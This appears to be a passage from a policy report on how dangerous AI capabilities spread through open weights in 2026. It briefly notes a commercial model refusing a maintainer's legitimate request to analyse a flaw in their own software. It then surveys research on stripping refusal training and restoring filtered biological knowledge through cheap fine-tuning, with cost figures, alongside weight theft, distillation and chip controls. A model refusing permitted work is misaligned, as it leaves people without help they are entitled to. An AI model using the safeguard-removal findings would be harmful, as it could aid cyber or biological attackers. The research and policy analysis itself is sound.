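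By contrast, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) had found a few weeks earlier that Kimi K3 couldn't build a complete exploit for any of 41 flaws, while the best closed models built them for about 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Yet Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, so by that measure open models lagged by less than four months. They had not matched the reliability of the best closed models, which succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, but the first success may matter more to an attacker who can easily try again. Defenders deciding how quickly to repair software should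 therefore plan for the short end of the estimates, and should not rely on tests of the best open model if those tests are more than a few weeks old.

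## Experiments on making a model safe before its weights are released

Some AI developers accept that strangers will copy and alter an open model, so they have tried to make sure before releasing it that the copies can't do much harm. Similarly, a nursery can sell a plant that would otherwise become invasive, as long as every plant it sells is sterile. Prevention can't work after the weights are released.

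### What ends at release

Monitoring, bans and withdrawal work through the developer's service, which people with their own copy of the weights don't need. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People download that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

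A developer can supply separate software that blocks dangerous requests, but users can leave it off. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. Releasing in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, only postpones the loss of control. In principle, a developer could encrypt a model so that copies work only with the developer's help, but Casper and colleagues note that current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters. gpt-oss-120b is thousands of times larger.

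When a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguards included are those built into the weights during training. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, try to make the refusals hard to undo, or keep dangerous material out of the training data.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, which is probably why refusals are easy to undo.

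In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open models in nine ways, trying about 40 settings for each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific, convincing help). They counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. This excluded misleading results, such as a model that became very compliant but whose general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so its advice would have been of little use.

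All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective alteration. Larger models were not protected by their size, and in a smaller test a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. Further training weakened the refusals even when the material was harmless, so a company adapting a model for its own business could remove the safeguard by accident.

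OpenAI got a similar result with gpt-oss before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company produced a version that refused almost nothing and was as capable as before. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that, soon after the release, others made hundreds of versions without refusals. Someone who wants such a version therefore doesn't need to know how to make one.

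### Training against later alteration

Some researchers try to build safeguards that keep working after someone alters the model. One approach trains the model to stay safe despite simulated versions of an attacker's changes. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

The inventors of these methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training. A step is one small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams tested the methods, even the best held for only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats that figure. Casper and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that each method trains the model against only a narrow class of alterations. Several hundred steps is very little protection,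 since even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven of these methods to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four made almost no difference on the two models that had already been post-trained. Two others cut the Llama models' general scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, but the average harmfulness score after malicious alteration was still at least 0.70. The seventh lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

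The methods did better against an attack deliberately weakened by stopping it early. With careful tuning, one method reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though only to 0.41 on another. This protection might help against accidental damage, but a determined attacker has no reason to stop early.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned a dangerous fact, an attacker has to teach it that fact instead of just getting the model to reveal it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Software searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats and cleared about 92% of the documents immediately. For the most strictly filtered model, the team discarded the rest. For another, a second program checked the flagged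 documents from the final phase of training and kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The team then asked the models questions about biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard set of questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model never saw the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general abilities showed no loss.

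The filtered models also resisted attack more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods had. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, which took about 10,000 steps, and found substantial resistance throughout. Further training on harmless data, which quickly undid circuit breaking, didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

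But the filtered models could still answer questions when someone supplied a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That argument is reasonable for simple questions, but a dangerous project might require finding and combining many sources. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model without the background knowledge is worse at finding and combining sources. Adding circuit breaking made the models less able to use supplied passages, though no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien's team also taught the models false biology, which often improved their scores on the threat questions.

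Another weakness is that filtering can be cheap to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to cost more than the computing. They used an existing collection that had cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The main obstacle to restoring this kind of knowledge is therefore finding and recognising the right text.

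### Evo 2 and other biological models

Biological models are a harder case because much of the data left out of their training is public. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well leaving data out of training worked by giving Evo 2 some of the missing data. After less than an hour of training on one specialised chip, Evo 2 could model a virus species it had not seen about as well as ordinary DNA, provided that the new data included close relatives of that species. The ability carried over poorly to more distant relatives. In one virus family, 2,000 steps of training produced no significant improvement on a group held back from the new data.

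Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 could rank the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people. Its correlation with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours of retraining. That is close to the score of a comparable model trained without the filter. More worryingly, the researchers got 0.159 from the released model's internal activity without retraining it, so the filter had hidden part of this ability rather than prevented it. Still, a correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are limited and not readily exploitable for harm.

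Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also studied Evo 2 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, and their retraining improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But it is unclear how much of these abilities the data filter had removed, because nobody had a version of Evo 2 trained on the full data for comparison.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at them and had little effect on how they handled other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, compared with 99% as much for other mutations. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford found the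 same trend in small language models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). This is encouraging, since the most capable open models are far larger than any of these.

However, retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and it was cheap.

| Model | Material left out | Computing cost of restoring the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Text on threat-related biology | Under $100 |
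| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | About $3 to $116, depending on the measure |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 |

The Evo 2 costs assume $4 per chip-hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues use, and none of the figures includes the cost of finding the data. For the protein models, a twentyfold increase in size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the cost of restoration by a factor of between 32 and 83. Restoring a model of 300 billion parameters, roughly the size of GLM-5.3, might therefore cost about $5,000 if cost grows only in proportion to size, and about $70,000 if it keeps growing as steeply as the upper estimate. These two figures are only a rough guide, because they extrapolate to a model that is a hundred times larger and of a different kind. But a serious criminal group could afford even the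 higher one.

The skill needed to retrain a model is becoming less of an obstacle too. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the research organisation GovAI warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models. It concludes that data filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it.

Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling the data. Their models didn't readily generalise to virus families missing from their training data, so withholding a few dangerous datasets could have a lasting effect. It is too late to do this for sequences already in public databases, but it could work for new ones. Anyone trying to make a virus would also have to obtain its DNA, which gives companies that screen DNA orders another chance to stop them.

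### The worst OpenAI could make its model do

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become without its safeguards, rather than relying on the safeguards to hold. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

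The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the others. The two were about equal on outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

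The hacking version improved only slightly. On professional-level contest puzzles, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and o3 still did better. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but risky against a live system whose owner might notice them.

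OpenAI also considered the marginal risk of a release, which is the danger it adds beyond that of models attackers can already download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b. The altered version was usually the best open model, but often only narrowly. On the SecureBio tests it was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI hadn't retrained the rival models in the same way, so they could probably have scored higher, which would make the difference smaller.

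This is a sensible way to judge a single release, since one more shipment of a species does little harm if the species is already established everywhere. But every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn release a model 3 points better than the best available, each release looks minor, but the best open model ends up 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute danger as well. Özcan and colleagues call the comparison a "moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests.

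Such tests are still rare. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it to do harm. The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models failed on the company's simulated networks in August 2025, but less than a year later the open model Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The networks were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress exactly, but the fact that a release looked minor in 2025 is weak evidence about the risk of a release in 2026.

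### Which capabilities developers can leave out

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in relatively few documents and is hard to work out from other information. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why it worked for threat-related biology but has done poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts. Casper and colleagues add that filtering a whole scientific field seems to last better than filtering a niche topic within it. It also removes more useful knowledge.

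Training data has to be filtered thoroughly. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as would be expected from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. The remaining half probably taught the model much the same things. This is evidence against light filtering, but not against the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

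Hacking is much harder to leave out of a model's training because so much of it is ordinary programming. When the altered gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was usually because of a general weakness, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too soon on promising approaches. A developer that fixed those weaknesses to build a better programming assistant would probably also make the model better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is further evidence of this, since Z.ai attributed its gains to post-training rather than to a change in the pretraining text.

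Removing guides to breaking into computers from the training data might slow some attackers. Removing the skill itself would also require removing much of what the model knows about reading code and finding errors, which programmers pay for and defenders need to repair software. Casper and colleagues still list filtering for hacking as an open question. It looks unpromising for any model meant to be good at programming.

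### A fixed attack and a permanent release

A safeguard that fails in the laboratory will almost certainly fail in the real world. Passing a laboratory test is much weaker evidence that a safeguard works, because it shows only that the attacks tried did not succeed within the budget used. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well safeguards for open models work in the real world.

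An attacker can also wait for the cost of restoring a missing ability to fall. If it fell as fast as the projected cost of training, a cost of $70,000 would drop to $70 in five years. New training methods can bring out abilities that nobody could test for at release, as happened with Llama-3-405B.

Many groups can also attack a released model. If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance a year of undoing a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds in the first year is 63%, and that group can then publish its version for everyone else. A test by one team, even a skilled one, gives little information about this risk.

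Laboratory tests are more useful for comparing safeguards and estimating how much delay each might provide. On that basis, strict data filtering is clearly the best of the three methods for narrow scientific knowledge. But the delay ends early if another developer releases an equally capable model without the filter.

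## What controls on chips, copying and theft have achieved

Because a rival's release can undo one developer's precautions, companies and governments also try to stop other developers from catching up. Companies guard their models' weights against theft and try to keep rivals from training on their models' answers, while governments restrict sales of advanced chips. Some evidence suggests that these measures slow the spread of a capability, but none shows that they have stopped it.

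### Guarding the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result of all the data, research and computing that went into it, as the research organisation RAND points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level is meant to withstand a stronger attacker. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to stop a government that has made the theft a priority, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

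Much of the work consists of keeping the weights in fewer places. According to the talk, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops but will probably move them into data centres. The size of the file also makes theft harder. Kimi K3's compressed weights take up about 1,500 GB, which a thief could copy out in a little over three hours at one gigabit per second, but would need two weeks to copy at a hundredth of that speed. A developer can therefore make theft slower and easier to notice by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Such a limit should still leave room for the model's answers, which are mostly text and need far less capacity.

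Stopping a determined government is much harder. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is still turning level 5 into a standard companies could adopt.

Few thefts of model weights are known, but this is weak evidence that theft is rare. As SecurityWeek noted in 2024, a skilled attacker can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the victim may never find out. People know about the LLaMA leak of 2023 because someone posted the weights publicly. The leak also seems to have come from someone with permission to use the weights, so better protection against unauthorized access would not have prevented it.

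Research methods are even harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A rival that learns a method still has to train its own model, but it can skip many failed experiments.

Guarding the weights of a released model probably delays a would-be thief at most until an open model reaches similar ability, which for hacking takes 4 to 7 months. Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months, and nobody has shown that it stole anything. Security matters more for a model that its developer keeps secret, since a theft could give someone else a capability long before rivals know it is possible.

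### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so guarding the weights doesn't prevent it. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting set of 10,750 examples in two languages. The case is one of many in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and keep reusing it.

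A busy company might ask a model 5,000 questions in normal business, so a copying project of that size is hard to spot. Larger campaigns are more conspicuous, but their organisers can divide them among many accounts. A White House memo of April 2026 accused foreign groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to Daily AI Bites' *Model Distillation Wars*. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but those restrictions only give them grounds to close accounts they have identified.

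Governments have so far done little to stop distillation, which is not illegal in itself. When US officials complained about it to Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. China's commerce ministry has since replied that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

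Distillation can pass on selected skills but not everything a leading model does, and the student model still needs chips for its own training. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Even so, containment fails if the copied skills include the dangerous one.

The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that developer's models. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have to stop nearly every capable distiller, since the others could learn from any that succeeded.

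It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models catching up. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a figure, and each had an obvious interest in its answer.

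Z.ai planned to release a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, according to an unnamed source cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards contributed to a delay of about a month.

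That same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. According to Z.ai, a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, the safeguards should have caused a larger setback. But it is too early to be sure, and Z.ai may have been training on answers collected before the safeguards improved.

### Restricting chips

Chips are easier to control than files because nobody can copy a chip. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

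Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H800, which complied with the rules. DeepSeek then used it to train a model that alarmed American competitors. In testimony to a US House committee in 2025, Allen cited an estimate of $5.576m for the final training run, at $2 per chip-hour, which works out at about 2.8 million chip-hours. He stressed that the estimate left out hundreds of earlier experiments. Even so, the first version of the controls didn't stop a Chinese company from getting close to the frontier.

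Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the required licences. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said that companies had needed such licences since 2023. But according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, data centres that had received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

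Smuggling makes the effect of the controls even harder to measure, because nobody can tell how far they have reduced China's supply without a reliable count of smuggled chips. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that in July 2026 the White House's science adviser suggested that Moonshot had evaded the chip restrictions, and that BIS was investigating Chinese firms' use of the chips.

The policy has also changed direction, so the record since 2022 is not a test of one consistent policy. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the chips China could previously buy legally. Instead of presuming it would refuse a licence, BIS began reviewing applications case by case under strict conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

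Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers days after announcing Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Surging demand can overwhelm any company, so the export controls may not fully explain the shortage.

A shortage like this could even encourage open release. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, but a developer that can't serve all its potential customers loses less revenue as a result. Chinese developers have other reasons to publish. One commentator told DW that open release brings in developers around the world to test and improve a model. The commentator also said the chip restrictions had forced Chinese laboratories to be more efficient.

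### How much time fewer chips cost

The estimate that the computation needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months gives a rough idea of the delay. If a developer has only 1/k of the computing it would otherwise have, better methods make up the difference after

8.4 × log₂(k) months

Each halving of a developer's computing power would delay it by 8.4 months, so cutting it to a tenth would delay it by 28 months. These figures probably overstate the delay for a developer that can copy tested methods or distil other models. By the same formula, Epoch's computation estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 would trail GPT-5 by 29 months, but it trailed by less than six.

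Some capability gains need few additional chips. GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, so a control that only made new base models harder to train might not have delayed it.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the United States closed part of the gap in its chip controls. Until then, a Chinese company could often use a foreign data centre to access chips it wasn't allowed to import. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through remote access.

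Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to export the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for US-owned customers.

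"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. With that many chips, repeating DeepSeek's final training run would take about five months. A company would struggle to get around the limit by renting just under it in several places, because data centres that share work over a network count as one, and splitting a training run between unconnected centres is very difficult.

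The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. The Business Times reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule could also delay GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are forecasts, and Chinese companies may find other suppliers or get licences.

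Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would less than double its average lag behind the best closed model. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind on the day it comes out, and falls further behind until the next release. Moonshot's newest model would be eight months behind on average with a release every six months, and 11 months behind with one a year. The extra three months could be useful to defenders, but only if no other open model was as capable in the meantime. The delay would be longer if having fewer chips also made each new model weaker on release.

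### Export laws for the weights themselves

Governments can also restrict model weights directly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with the most computation. It exempted advanced open models because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat, according to Caixin Global (2025).

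Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the export classification for model weights, so the control on model weights was hardly tested.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). It could also restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

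The official notice, the Chinese commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry also promised nearly automatic licences for future open-source releases and said that access through a website or app would not count as exporting the model. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final version takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release within a week of the announcement, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). For most open models, the draft would therefore give the government a record of releases but hardly delay them.

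Exempting public weights makes practical sense because an export licence controls transfers across a border, and anyone abroad can already download a public model. A licence requirement would burden law-abiding companies without removing any copies. Chinese companies also want foreign customers, and they had warned regulators that tighter controls could limit adoption of their technology abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

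The size threshold is a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the limit, but it was much better at building exploits than Kimi K3, which exceeds the limit. GLM-5.4 is also well below the limit, though it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The restriction on technology for finding flaws targets the danger more directly, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that GLM-5.3 was already downloadable when China published the draft.

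The US government has been reluctant to restrict open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defended them in July 2026 while accusing Moonshot of distillation. Axios suggests that this distinction could let the government act against particular Chinese companies without broadly limiting open weights. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to the Chinese statement that CSET translated. Ending that access might reduce Chinese developers' influence in the United States, but attackers elsewhere would still have their copies.

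### When one developer publishes

Containment has to hold back every developer that might publish, because one release is enough to spread the capability. Suppose three developers would otherwise release open models with a certain hacking ability after five, seven and nine months. Delaying only the fastest by six months would postpone the first open release by two months, because the second developer would still release its model after seven. Delaying all three by six months would postpone the first release by six.

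Chip controls slow many Chinese developers at once, which is an advantage over measures against a single company. But they don't slow American developers, who may also publish their models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They affect criminals who might use a published model only by delaying its release.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding them against theft is pointless, though the developer's unreleased models still need protection. Distillation also becomes easier, because anyone can generate as many answers as they can afford without an account that the developer could close. They can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which can teach a student model more than the finished text does. The safeguards of developers who keep their weights private then protect only the abilities that the published model lacks.

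Chip controls still have some effect after a model is published, because they limit who can train the next model or serve the published one to millions of customers. They do little to stop a small group from using it. In compressed form, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 173 GB, which fits on three H100 chips. The threshold in the November rule is about 250 times higher than three chips, and the rule applies only to computing for companies from the listed countries, so a criminal elsewhere could rent three chips without breaking it.

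## Hacking capability in 2026, from restricted access to open weights

As the ability to build software exploits became more widespread in 2026, companies and governments tried several of the strategies on the invasion curve and left an unusually detailed record.

### Before and after the April jump

In early 2026, AI models were much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search the Firefox browser's code, and in two weeks it found 22 flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into exploits. Only two attempts worked, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage but didn't expect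 this to last very long.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at building Firefox exploits 181 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend. A month after Mythos Preview's launch, a newer version completed AISI's second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). No earlier model had completed it.

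Anthropic chose to contain the model rather than delete it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

### How vetted access works

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chooses which organisations can use the model, and they access it through Anthropic's service. They mostly search code they control, so findings go straight to people who can fix the flaws. The model costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and members initially pay with $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

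People who find a flaw in somebody else's software normally tell the maintainers privately and publish the details only after the maintainers have had time to fix it. Maintainers also have to weed out false reports, which AI can produce in large numbers. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted reports more when each included a short test case, a demonstration of the flaw and a proposed fix.

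OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. It also made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Both companies require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking.

Vetting helps because a defender testing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it may send the model the same request. If the developer doesn't know who is asking, it has to refuse both or help both. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions a commercial model that refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source maintainer's own software. The developer could have lifted that refusal for a vetted user.

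The obvious drawback is that most defenders are not on the list. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai had a product to promote, but the point is fair. Organisations on the list can also lose access. After a US shutdown of Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model in the series, about 100 vetted organisations got it back on 26 June, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

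### What defenders did with the head start

Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026).

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of the 423 bugs to Mythos Preview in one release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview and the rest with other models or older methods. In total, Mythos Preview accounts for roughly 308 bugs, or 73%.

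Mozilla had also already built the software that pointed the model at one file after another and had it reproduce each suspected flaw to weed out false alarms. With Opus 4.6 and other tools, Mozilla had fixed 60 to 70 bugs a month in February and March, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Some of April's increase would therefore probably have happened without Mythos Preview.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs, even high-severity ones, to take over a computer. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether each bug could be exploited, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more.

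More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, which is probably why it could use its head start so quickly and why its experience is a poor guide to what happened elsewhere. By late September, according to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Far fewer repairs are on record. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck, which did the review, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

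The ledger can't include every repair, because Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Partners may not report flaws in their own code to Anthropic, and some maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But even if the true number of repairs were five times higher, nearly four-fifths of the flaws in the ledger would still be unrepaired.

Fixes also have to be installed, which the blogger jyn argues is now the hardest part, because many critical systems need a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid an outage. A repaired version of Linux doesn't protect a power company that still runs a Windows server from 2012.

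Some of Firefox's protection came from changing its design rather than fixing individual bugs. Researchers had found several related ways to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and Mozilla changed the design to block the whole class. Mozilla later saw in its logs that AI models had repeatedly tried this route and failed. This kind of protection works no matter who has the model, and it doesn't require anyone to find the individual flaws first.

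### Rivals catch up

Anthropic's lead over other developers lasted 16 days or about three months, depending on whether GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol was the first OpenAI model to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. After that, containment depended on at least two companies.

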